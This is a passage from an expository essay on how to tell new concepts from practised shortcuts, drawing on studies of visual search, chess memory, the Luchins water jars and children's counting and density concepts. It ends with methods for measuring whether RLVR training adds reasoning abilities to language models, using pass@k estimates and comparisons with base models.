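Shiffrin and Schneider then tested what happened when the rule changed. Four new participants looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. They held four targets in mind while displays of two letters went by at five per second. At first they detected just over half of the targets, and after 1,500 trials about 90 per cent. After 2,100 trials the researchers swapped the roles of the two sets of letters and told the participants. Detection fell well below its starting level.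 The participants had first reached 90 per cent after about 900 trials, but they needed about 2,100 to reach it again after the swap.

They did worse than when they began because the shortcut was still working. They had trained themselves to notice the letters they now had to ignore. Losing the shortcut would only have returned them to their starting level.

Participants with far more practice had even more trouble. Over roughly 20,000 trials of various kinds, some had always looked for digits among consonants and the others for consonants among digits. After the swap, their rate of detecting both targets on a trial fell from about 80 per cent to about 20, and it hardly recovered over 12 blocks of 132 trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference. They had the concepts of a digit and a letter and understood the new instructions, but that did not stop the old response.

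Another of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments shows that something other than a shortcut can remove steps. They divided eight consonants into two groups of four, G, M, F and P against C, N, H and D, putting letters that look alike into different groups. On each trial, one group supplied the targets and the other the distractors, with the roles assigned at random. No letter was consistently a target, so the participants could not learn to notice particular letters automatically. At first they did worse with four targets than with two, but the difference disappeared over 24 sessions. It remained in a comparison condition with eight other consonants and no fixed groups.

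Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that the participants had learned the groups as categories. This new way of sorting the letters removed steps, because participants could check once whether a letter belonged to the target category instead of comparing it with each of four targets.

### Remembering a chessboard

Chess players also learn to take in several things at once. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

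The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that all three players could hold only about five chunks in mind, but that the master's chunks were familiar groups of four or five pieces. They supported this with the timing of the reconstructions. The players tended to place pieces in quick bursts with longer pauses between them, and Chase and Simon took a pause of two seconds or more to mark the start of a new chunk. Remembering whole games could not explain the master's advantage, because in a further test with nine positions, the master placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in the four that were recognised and 79 per cent in the other five.

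Chase and Simon had tested only three players on a few random boards, but across many later experiments strong players generally kept a small advantage on such boards. One explanation is that a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a player who knows tens of thousands of groups will spot more of them. If so, the small advantage supports the chunk theory. Later experiments also found that players remembered mirror images of positions less well than the originals, which suggests that a chunk records particular squares as well as the relations between the pieces.

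Chess chunks are specific to practised material, as a shortcut would be. But with only five seconds to look and five places in memory, a master can use them to hold a position that a beginner can't, much as in Rule and Piantadosi's five-symbol mind. We can't tell from the recall test whether the master also has chess concepts that the beginner lacks, because memorised arrangements would be enough to produce the result.

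### The practised method that hides an easier one

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a practised method can keep people from finding a simpler one. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known size. To get 100 units from jars of 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems that needed this method, they got one that also had an easier solution. To get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, they could use the practised method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or just 23 − 3. Many people kept using the long method. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) recount that when Luchins gave them a problem that only a short method could solve, they gave up and called it impossible.

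Luchins held that practice problems after the first made no difference to this effect. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested that claim in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems each. They then gave everyone two problems that either method could solve, followed by one that only the short method could solve.

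| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two problems | Solved the problem that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem caused most of the harm to people's choice of method, which helps to explain Luchins's impression. But it took much more practice before many people failed on problems that the practised method couldn't solve. With only about 14 students in each group, the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear. Students also became faster at using the practised method. Those given one practice problem took about 32 seconds to solve it, and those given 40 took about 18 seconds to solve the last one.

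The students could all subtract, and nearly all of those without practice solved the final problem, so the failures after 40 practice problems cannot be due to a missing concept. Using the long method also doesn't show that someone is unable to find the short one. Binz and Schulz (2021) reanalysed Luchins's results and treated the habit as a reasonable choice for someone with limited time, since looking for a better method takes effort and the old one has worked so far. The final problem is better evidence of rigidity, because the old method gives the wrong amount for it.

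### Changing what an action is worth

In the search and water-jar experiments, the researchers changed the rule or the problem. Researchers can also keep the task the same and change whether its result is worth having. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with rats, which cannot report why they act. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one of the two foods unattractive by pairing it with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but delivered no food.

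A rat that presses the lever to get the food should press less if that food now repels it, whereas a rat that presses out of habit, triggered simply by the sight of the lever, should carry on. The food must be withheld during the test, because a rat that received the unattractive food could learn on the spot to stop pressing. The second food is a control, since illness alone might make a rat less active. The rats pressed less when the food they had worked for had become unattractive than when the other food had, so their pressing depended on what they currently wanted.

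These rats had received only modest training. In experiments published in 1982, Adams found that rats given 500 rewarded presses, rather than 100, kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The extra practice appeared to have made the action independent of its goal. The result has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the same shift through extra training. The devaluation test is useful for finding out whether an action still depends on its goal, but long practice may not remove that dependence.

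### Which marks also fit a new concept

When learners improve only on practised items and return to the old procedure on new ones, that is good evidence of a shortcut. Logan's participants, for example, went back to counting when they met unfamiliar letters. Narrow gains alone are weaker evidence. A pupil who learns about negative numbers from a thermometer may not think of using them for debts, even though the concept is new to him. Broad gains can also come from a shortcut, as with the stacking rule.

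Vanished intermediate steps are as consistent with a new concept as with compilation, because participants who learned letter categories no longer had to check each target separately. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to test people on unpractised members of the category. Only someone who has grasped what the members have in common, rather than memorised a list, can classify a new one immediately. Shiffrin and Schneider's categories don't allow this test, because the experimenters grouped letters that had nothing else in common.

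*Poor adjustment when the rule or goal changes* can come from an established concept as well as from a shortcut, as Rule and Piantadosi's example of Newton and relativity suggests. The two differ in whether the person could work out the right answer slowly. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants knew which letters had become targets and could have found them in a display that stayed on the screen, but at five displays per second the old response interfered. A physicist who has only Newton's concepts would still predict the wrong result after a week of calculation.

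## What conceptual change looks like in children, students and brains

The best-documented cases of people gaining new concepts come from children, and Susan Carey has given the most detailed account of them. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) compares a person's system of linked concepts before and after a change. Sometimes the later system simply has more expressive power, as when a child who knows only whole numbers comes to see one half as a number. In other cases the two systems are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither can fully express beliefs formulated in the other.

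Incommensurability comes from changes in the concepts themselves, for example when one splits into two. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) recount in *On differentiation* that the seventeenth-century members of the Florentine Academy, the first people to use thermometers systematically, had a single concept where we have heat and temperature. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black separated the two. He used the concept of heat to explain how much heat it takes to melt snow, and the concept of temperature to explain when water freezes.

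Concepts may also merge. Galileo replaced Aristotle's natural and artificial motion with a single concept of motion, and children who regard objects, liquids and air as quite different kinds of thing later treat them all as matter. The core of a concept, the property people consider most essential to it, may change too. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, reports that four- and five-year-olds typically do not realise that all animals have babies. They know many animals, but reproduction is not central to what they mean by "animal".

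When one concept splits into two, it is hard to translate between the old concept and the new ones. Suppose a child has a single concept covering both weight and density, and says that steel is heavier than aluminium. If we take this to be about weight, it is false of a steel pin and an aluminium ladder. If we take it to be about density, we credit the child with a distinction they have not yet drawn.

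### Weight and density

To find out whether young children have such a concept, Smith and colleagues tested 78 children aged three to nine. They first ruled out a confusion between weight and size. The children predicted which of eight cubes would fit into a box and which would crush a foam-rubber bridge. Some cubes were large and light or small and heavy, and a child who confused size with weight would get those wrong. The children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but these were no more frequent for cubes whose size and weight conflicted than for the others.

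In the first density task, the children practised sorting twelve pieces of metal into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". They then sorted ten new blocks, all covered in yellow paper so that they had to judge by size and weight. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium one 300, so a child who sorted by weight alone would put at least one of them in the wrong family. In another task, the child held a small steel block and a large, heavier aluminium one and had to say which was steel. A third task used uncovered cylinders of brass, aluminium and wood, and the child had to say whether one was made of a heavier kind of stuff.

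Combining the three tasks gives the following numbers of children:

| Age | Judged by weight alone, or showed no clear pattern | Mixed weight and density | Separated density from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that the youngest children had a concept of weight but not of density. The children in the middle column allowed for size on some blocks and ignored it on others. They had some sense of "heavy for its size", but used it interchangeably with plain heaviness.

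Density also seemed to influence some children's judgments of weight. When asked which of two cylinders was heavier, eleven children gave answers that suggested this, for example by choosing a small, dense cylinder over a larger, heavier one. Eight of the eleven were also in the mixed group, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. Children who had both concepts, and merely found density harder to work out, would have had no reason to use it in answering a question about weight.

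A single failure is weak evidence that a child lacks a distinction, because each task has its own difficulties. In the simple weight comparisons, 89 per cent of the errors came from children saying that two unequal cylinders weighed the same, probably because they could not feel the difference. In the sorting task, children in the mixed group did better when they had recently handled a block of similar size in the other metal, which made the comparison easier. A missing distinction should cause failures on every task that requires it and not on others, so failures that occur and disappear together are better evidence than any single failure.

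Beliefs unrelated to sorting metal changed at about the same ages. Three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a polystyrene ball weighed nothing, and three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that it weighed a tiny bit. When the researchers kept halving a piece of clay and a lighter piece of play dough, half of the oldest children insisted that the clay would always be heavier, and none of the four-year-olds did. These changes make sense together if children first used "weight" to mean how heavy something feels and later used it to mean a property of all matter. More practice at comparing blocks would not explain why they changed their minds about tiny or very light objects.

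Carey reports that the connection extends to arithmetic. Children who believe that numbers can be divided forever also tend to think that matter can be divided forever and that small pieces of it have some weight, while children who think of numbers only as whole numbers believe neither of these things about matter.

Smith and colleagues saw each child at one age, so they inferred the course of change by comparing different children. They acknowledge that the changes do not all happen at exactly the same time in an individual, so they occur "together" only approximately. Kloos et al. (2010) dispute that the children lack a distinction. They argue that such errors arise when relations immediately available in the situation compete with one another, and they note that adults also mistake heaviness for density.

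Mistakes on a later task are harder to explain that way. TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material* describes how children first compare same-sized cylinders of brass, aluminium and hard plastic to find out which material is heaviest. They then judge the materials again from different amounts of each. They can answer from what they have just learned, without working out density. If a large piece of aluminium still changes their minds about brass, the cause is not poor calculation, although the weight of the large piece may distract them.

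### Wrong categories and small pieces

The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks the hardest conceptual changes are those in which students have put something in the wrong basic category. Many students think of electric current as a substance that a battery stores and a bulb uses up, when it is a process. More facts about current do not help, because the students interpret each one as a fact about a substance.

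James Slotta and Chi tested this idea in 2006. They taught one group of students about a type of process in which many small parts interact, using examples such as the spreading of a gas but not mentioning electricity. This group and a comparison group then studied the same text on electricity, and the trained students improved more on electricity problems. The training supplied no answers to these problems but changed what the students could learn from the text, which is the fifth claim a tester might make about a learner.

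The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that students have anything as orderly as a wrong theory or a wrong category. Wittmann's *Using resource graphs to represent conceptual change* describes this approach, in which knowledge consists of many small pieces that are neither right nor wrong in themselves. "Closer means stronger" is true of the warmth of a fire, but it misleads people who use it to explain why summer is hot. "Dying away" fits both a ringing bell and a box that slides to a stop. Students who apply such pieces to waves may expect two pulses on a string to bounce off each other, as two balls would.

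DiSessa and Bruce Sherin also complained that theories of conceptual change lacked a clear definition of a concept. They proposed that one kind of concept consists of ways of picking out information from a situation and a network of ideas about what follows from that information. Wittmann gives the example of a driver who sees something small, orange and slow fall in front of the car and does not swerve, because it is probably a leaf. The same driver would swerve for something small, grey and fast. On this view, students improve by learning when to use each piece of knowledge and how to combine the pieces, and they may not need any new ones.

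The accounts make different predictions about consistency. If students have a coherent theory, they should give consistent answers to differently worded questions, but if they have a collection of separate ideas, a change in wording may prompt them to use a different one. In 2004 diSessa and colleagues repeated part of a Greek study that had classified nearly all its participants as holding one of a few consistent ideas of force. Their American participants were much less consistent. A tester therefore has to measure consistency for each concept rather than assume it.

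The children who mixed weight and density were inconsistent from one block to the next, which fits diSessa's view quite well. Smith and colleagues considered a similar objection, that if "heavy" and "heavy for its size" are distinct components, the child already has two concepts. They answered that each component would need its own generalisations to count as a concept. Black, for example, had some laws about heat, others about temperature, and some that related them. The children in the middle group had no such separate generalisations and applied both components to the same questions without noticing a difference. This seems the better criterion, because it tests what a learner can do with a distinction as well as whether traces of it appear.

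In *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, Alison Gopnik accepts that children's concepts change but doubts that this requires a radical break. She argues that children revise their ideas with the same probabilistic methods from the start. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to say exactly what a child gains, by treating each intuitive theory as a small programming language. A language for thinking about other people has terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", and someone who thinks about a new situation writes a new program in it. A three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs has a different language, and acquiring that ability requires changing the language itself.

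Programmers often build such special-purpose languages out of a general one, like Python. A child could likewise extend the language of one theory with parts that the rest of the mind already had. Fodor's conclusion might then hold for the general language, even though the child gained thoughts that the old theory could not express.

### Learning to count

Counting is the best test case because researchers have studied each step closely. American middle-class children can recite number words and count objects shortly after their second birthday, but Carey reports that they take another year and a half to two years to learn how counting represents number.

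Psychologists follow this progress with the *Give-N task*. *Early number word learning* describes a version in which an experimenter asks a child to give a puppet one toy car from a pile. After each success the experimenter asks for one more car, and after each failure for one fewer. A child is a "two-knower" if they give two cars when asked in at least two of three attempts, but fail to give three in at least two of three attempts. A child who can give five cars in two of three attempts is classified as a *cardinal-principle knower*, someone who understands that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

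Children typically become one-knowers first and two-knowers seven to nine months later. Then they learn "three" and sometimes "four", one at a time. Children who get past four can generally give any number they can comfortably count to, as if they had learned the meanings of all the remaining number words at once. Researchers do not find children who spend months as five-knowers and then months as six-knowers.

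Carey explains this leap by the limits of what children have to build on. Infants have one system that tracks individual objects, but no more than three or four, and another that estimates larger quantities, but too roughly to tell 10 from 11. The grammar that young children learn gives them "a", "some" and plurals. None of these can represent exactly ten, so the concept of ten cannot be a simple combination of concepts that any one of them already supplies.

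Her proposed mechanism is *bootstrapping*. The child first memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as placeholders, words with an order but no other meaning, much like "a, b, c, d". The child then connects the first few words to small sets held in memory, so "two" applies to any collection that can be matched, item by item, with a remembered pair. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. The child concludes that this holds throughout the list, and words such as "seven" acquire exact meanings.

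Carey uses the same idea to explain how older pupils separate weight from density. They can repeat the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" before they have distinct concepts to attach to its terms. One curriculum gives the formula meaning with drawings of dots spread evenly across boxes. The dots stand for weight, the boxes for volume and the number of dots per box for density. The curriculum also challenges pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing by pointing out that fifty grains weigh something.

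Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) object in *Do children learn the integers by induction?* that the crucial inference about counting, that each next word means one more, does not yield the whole numbers. They imagine a girl called Jan who knows the words up to "nine", understands "one" to "three" and makes this inference. Her parent then teaches her that "ten" comes after "nine" and also after "nineteen". For Jan, "ten" means 10, 20, 30 and so on, and "eleven" means 11, 21, 31 and so on. Each next word still means one more, but Jan has not learned our number system.

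Real children sometimes have similar ideas. Rips and colleagues quote an interview with a six-year-old who maintained that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, had defended the induction by arguing that the first number words have definite meanings. Rips and colleagues reply that the problem remains even if Jan's "one", "two" and "three" have definite meanings. To rule out her system, a child would already have to know that the list never loops back, which is the kind of knowledge the induction was supposed to explain.

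In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) responds to a related paper by the same group, saying that they misunderstand what a precursor is. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* answers the charge of circularity with a computer model that learns to count. The model starts with operations that compare sets, find the next word in the counting list and let a rule call itself. It shows that a learner can build counting from these operations without circularity, but not how a child comes to have them.

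The objection also led to the practical question of what children know when they make the leap. To pass Give-N, a child only needs a routine of counting out objects until they reach the number word they heard, then handing the objects over. This routine works for every number the child can count to, so learning it would produce the same leap even if the child had no idea why it works.

The *unit task* tests the principle more directly. An experimenter says that there are four frogs in a box, adds one in full view and asks whether there are now five or six. In 2008 Barbara Sarnecka and Carey found that children who had passed Give-N did better on this task than children who had not, as Carey's account predicts. But in 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested 84 children who had passed Give-N and found that many did not know that adding one object means moving up one number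 word. Many could not even say which of two numbers in their own count list was larger. The children, including those who could count past 30, did better with numbers around 5 than with numbers around 25.

Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested children aged four to seven and found that they did not apply the principle to all the numbers they could count to until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count sets accurately. *Starting small* describes their knowledge in between as piecemeal, as it would be if they had stored separate facts, such as that six follows five and that ten follows nine. *What counts?* reports that, among 136 children, knowledge of "+1" sums and mastery of the rules for producing number words were both related to success. Even children who did well found it hard to express the same principle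 in arithmetic.

What looks like a sign of a new concept may therefore be a learned routine, and Carey's claim that a child who passes one such task passes them all does not hold for the unit task. Children may still gain the new concept, but two years later. Barner argues that children learn small and large numbers through different mechanisms, and that neither begins with infants' perception of quantity.

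Testers can check whether a child has learned a rule or memorised answers by using items the child has never met. *Everything is Infinite* describes a game in which the experimenter names a number in an invented language, such as "Mobi-five", and the child has to say what comes next. A correct answer shows that the child can extend a pattern of words, but not necessarily that the child understands quantity. In *Counting to Infinity*, Chu, Cheung and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds who had a productive rule for counting were more likely to believe that numbers never end, but having the rule was not directly linked to believing that one can always add one to a number.

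### Sudden stages from gradual learning

The counting leap looked like a conceptual change partly because it was sudden. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show that suddenness can be weak evidence of such a change. They analysed networks that learn the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly, a salmon can swim, an oak has bark and a rose has petals. The networks were *linear*, meaning that each layer only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. Such a network can compute nothing more with two layers of weights than with one.

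The two versions nevertheless learn very differently. Let s be the strength of a distinction in the training data, such as that between animals and plants. Let a be how far the deeper network has learned it at time t, a₀ the small value it starts from, and τ a constant that sets the speed of training. Then

> a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

If the one-layer network starts from zero, it follows

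> b(t) = s × (1 − e^(−t/τ)).

With s and τ set to 1 and a₀ to 0.001, the deeper network takes 2.4 units of time to learn the first 10 per cent of the distinction and reaches 90 per cent at 4.6. The one-layer network reaches 10 per cent at 0.1 and 90 per cent at 2.3. If the deeper network starts from an a₀ of one millionth instead, it takes 5.8 units to reach 10 per cent and only another 2.2 to reach 90. Someone who saw only the scores would report a long period without progress, followed by a breakthrough.

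The breakthrough comes from the same learning process as the slow period before it. In the deeper network, each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so both layers learn slowly while their weights are tiny. As the weights grow, both layers learn faster, until there is little error left to correct. The network learns strong distinctions first, so it separates animals from plants before birds from fish, much as children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

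The analysis also helps explain why some failures disappear together. The network's errors about "can move" and "has roots" shrink at the same time because both properties depend on the distinction between animals and plants. A joint improvement is therefore evidence that several abilities rely on one distinction, but it can happen without a moment of insight. The network does gain a distinction, since its internal activity is at first almost the same for a canary and an oak. But the one-layer network learns the same links between things and properties without a sudden improvement, and a person who switches from counting to remembering the answer may improve abruptly without gaining a new concept.

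### Old and new patterns in the brain

Researchers usually have to infer a person's old repertoire from behaviour, but in a series of experiments on monkeys they recorded it directly. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of monkeys and recorded the activity of roughly 90 neurons or small groups of neurons, which a computer turned into the movement of a cursor. The monkeys moved the cursor to targets without using their arms. Because the researchers had written the formula that linked activity to movement, they could change it and know exactly what the monkeys had to learn.

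Neurons' firing rates are correlated. Sadtler and colleagues found that about ten shared patterns, in various combinations, captured most of the coordinated activity they recorded. In a simplified example, two neurons always speed up and slow down together, and the cursor moves right when both are fast and left when both are slow. If the researchers reverse the directions, the monkey can succeed with its old patterns. If they require one neuron to be fast while the other is slow, the monkey needs a pattern it has not been producing.

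The real experiments made both kinds of change. Monkeys usually regained much of their control within a few hours when old combinations were enough, but made far less progress in that time when they needed combinations outside the old range. Matthew Golub and colleagues showed in 2018 that, during the quick learning, the monkeys kept nearly the same set of activity patterns and attached them to different intended movements, even though some patterns they did not use would have moved the cursor better.

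In a 2019 study, Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys more time. Over several days, the animals learned to control the cursor with formulas under which their old patterns of brain activity worked poorly, and new patterns appeared. Because the researchers knew the formula that converted activity into cursor movement, they could calculate how each pattern would move the cursor and establish that the new patterns produced the improvement.

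A new pattern of motor activity is not a new concept, and slow learning doesn't show that one has formed, since Logan's participants spent twelve sessions acquiring shortcuts. The experiments are most useful as an example of method. The researchers recorded the patterns the animals produced before training, chose a task that those patterns could or could not solve, and then checked whether success came from old patterns or new ones. But they recorded only a small number of neurons during one kind of task, so a monkey might already have produced some of the "new" patterns while climbing or reaching for food.

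## Measuring what the system could already do

As with the monkeys, a tester who wants to know what training added to a language model needs a record of what it could do before. The simplest way to get one is to keep a copy of the base model and run it as often as the budget allows. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the budget, including the number of attempts, the length limit, the tools and the hints.
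2. Run the base model and the trained model on every test problem within that budget.
3. Try cheap ways to get better answers from the base model, such as a different prompt.
4. Read the reasoning behind correct answers, at least for problems that a model rarely solves.
5. Report which problems the base model never solved, and how high its success rate on them could still be.

A base model given too few attempts or a bad prompt can fail at a task it could already do, which makes the ability look new when it appears after training. If nobody reads the base model's reasoning, its lucky guesses count as successes, and an ability it gained in training can be mistaken for one it already had.

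### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1024 is about 64 per cent. Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a test, and the result depends on how the successes are spread across them. Suppose one model always solves the same tenth of the problems, while another solves every problem on a tenth of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 10 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model still solves only a tenth of the test, while the second solves practically all of it.

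Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate pass@k from samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses, starts from n samples, of which c are correct. It gives the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

> pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

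where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of 256 samples is correct, a random 64 of them will include it a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@64 is 25 per cent. Using the observed rate of 1/256 in the first formula would give 22 per cent. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so a single lucky sample counts as a full success. Drawing more than k samples makes the result steadier.

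A run of failures limits how large the base model's success rate, p, can be, but never shows that it is zero. If the model fails 1,024 times in a row, p could still be about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate fails all 1,024 attempts about one time in twenty. Among 100 problems with that success rate, about five would look impossible. Ruling out a rate of 0.03 per cent with the same confidence would take about 10,000 failures in a row.

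### Lucky guesses

Many studies of RLVR use problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@1024, the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts, would be about 64 per cent. It would count as solving about 19 of the 30 problems set in a typical year. Final answers alone can't distinguish this program from a model that works out each problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts.

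Someone therefore has to read the reasoning to rule out lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for problems that a model had solved on fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. It had seven in the 2024 AIME. One was unclear, and the base model had a valid solution to five of the other six. The model trained with RLVR had valid solutions to four of its six. Most of the rare successes therefore came from valid reasoning, but on the harder test a noticeable share did not. Lucky guesses are less of a risk with programming problems, because it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

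### When base models catch up

Yue and colleagues made these checks as part of a larger study that started a dispute over whether RLVR adds any abilities. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that developers had trained by RLVR. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and sampling settings, and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up on every test and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the AIME, one base model started nearly 30 per cent behind its trained version but eventually overtook it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. They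 concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ones.

The base models received no worked examples in the prompt, although base models often produce badly formatted or meaningless text without them. This probably made the base models look weaker than they were, so it can't explain why they caught up.

The base model can have a higher pass@k even if training added something, because the trained model may have learned to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve even more others. A better measure is the share of problems that only the trained model solves. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that this share in Yue and colleagues' study was at most 1 per cent on the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with up to 1,024 attempts.

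### Why training can lose solutions

In Zhou's results, the two curves cross for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After RLVR | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| After RLVR with protection for rarely solved problems | 29.0 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

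Training more than doubled the model's score when it had one attempt per problem, but slightly lowered the score when it had 256. Zhou traced the losses to problems that the base model solved on roughly 0.2 to 10 per cent of its attempts. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, the share of such problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about 39 percentage points.

The likely cause is that rare answers are hard to learn when successful samples are scarce. With a success rate of 1 per cent, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, rewards on easier problems keep changing the shared weights, so the rare solution can disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

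To test this explanation, Zhou had the base model attempt each training problem eight times. For problems it failed all eight times, Zhou replaced the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model's behaviour. The last row of the table shows the results. The drop in pass@256 was therefore a side effect of one way of training, not a limit on what rewards can do. The drop also doesn't happen on every test. On MATH-500, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent.

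The rise to 73.0 per cent does not show that the protected model found new kinds of solution either, and Zhou does not claim that it did. A model that solves a problem in 0.2 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 2 per cent, the chance is over 99 per cent. In terms of the five claims, the model has become more reliable, which alone can make a result newly reachable within 256 attempts.

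### Early gains that may be formatting

The result can also depend on which version of the model a tester starts from. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a number puzzle called Countdown, for which a computer can list every solution. Given 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. They trained a model with 3 billion weights and tested saved copies of it on 150 puzzles it had not seen.

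| | Base model | After 50 steps | After 275 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all possible solutions found | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

Training appears to have expanded what the model could solve if we compare only the first and last columns, but to have shrunk it if we start at step 50. The early rise may come mostly from better formatting. The base model put its answer in the required format less than 3 per cent of the time, so fewer than eight of its 256 attempts could be marked right, however many had correct arithmetic. A few formatted examples in the prompt would give a fairer baseline.

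Despite the later fall, the model could still complete many solutions that it now rarely began. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, such as "4 ×", and looked at openings that the final model rarely used. Without help, the model completed a solution with one of these openings in 1.8 per cent of attempts. When they supplied the opening number and operation, it did so in 21.2 per cent.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same early rise at a much larger scale, when they applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion weights. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", and suggest that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage.

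The levelling off fits Yue and colleagues' account of later training well. The early rise is harder to interpret because the base model seldom wrote out its reasoning, and the developers repeatedly doubled the length limit during this stage, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The model could have raised its pass@1024 by learning to write long answers in the right format, without learning any new mathematics. Tang and colleagues say that training unlocked "dormant" patterns, and that it cannot supply mathematical concepts that were missing from the original training text. A stronger reading of "discovery" would require evidence that the base model still failed on these problems after a good prompt had got it to reason at length.

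### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang's study examines the length limit directly. It covers twenty released models that developers had trained with RLVR, each compared with the model it started from. The starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, so this is a different case from most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

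- *Finishing* is the change from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is the change from being right more often on finished answers.
- *Reach* is what the trained model scores on problems that the base model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus what the base model scores on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

Suppose the base model finishes 50 per cent of its answers and 80 per cent of those are right, which gives a score of 40 per cent. After training, it finishes 75 per cent and 84 per cent of those are right, which gives a score of 63 per cent. Leaving reach aside, finishing accounts for 21 of the 23 points gained, (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.84, and reliability accounts for the other 2, 0.50 × (0.84 − 0.80).

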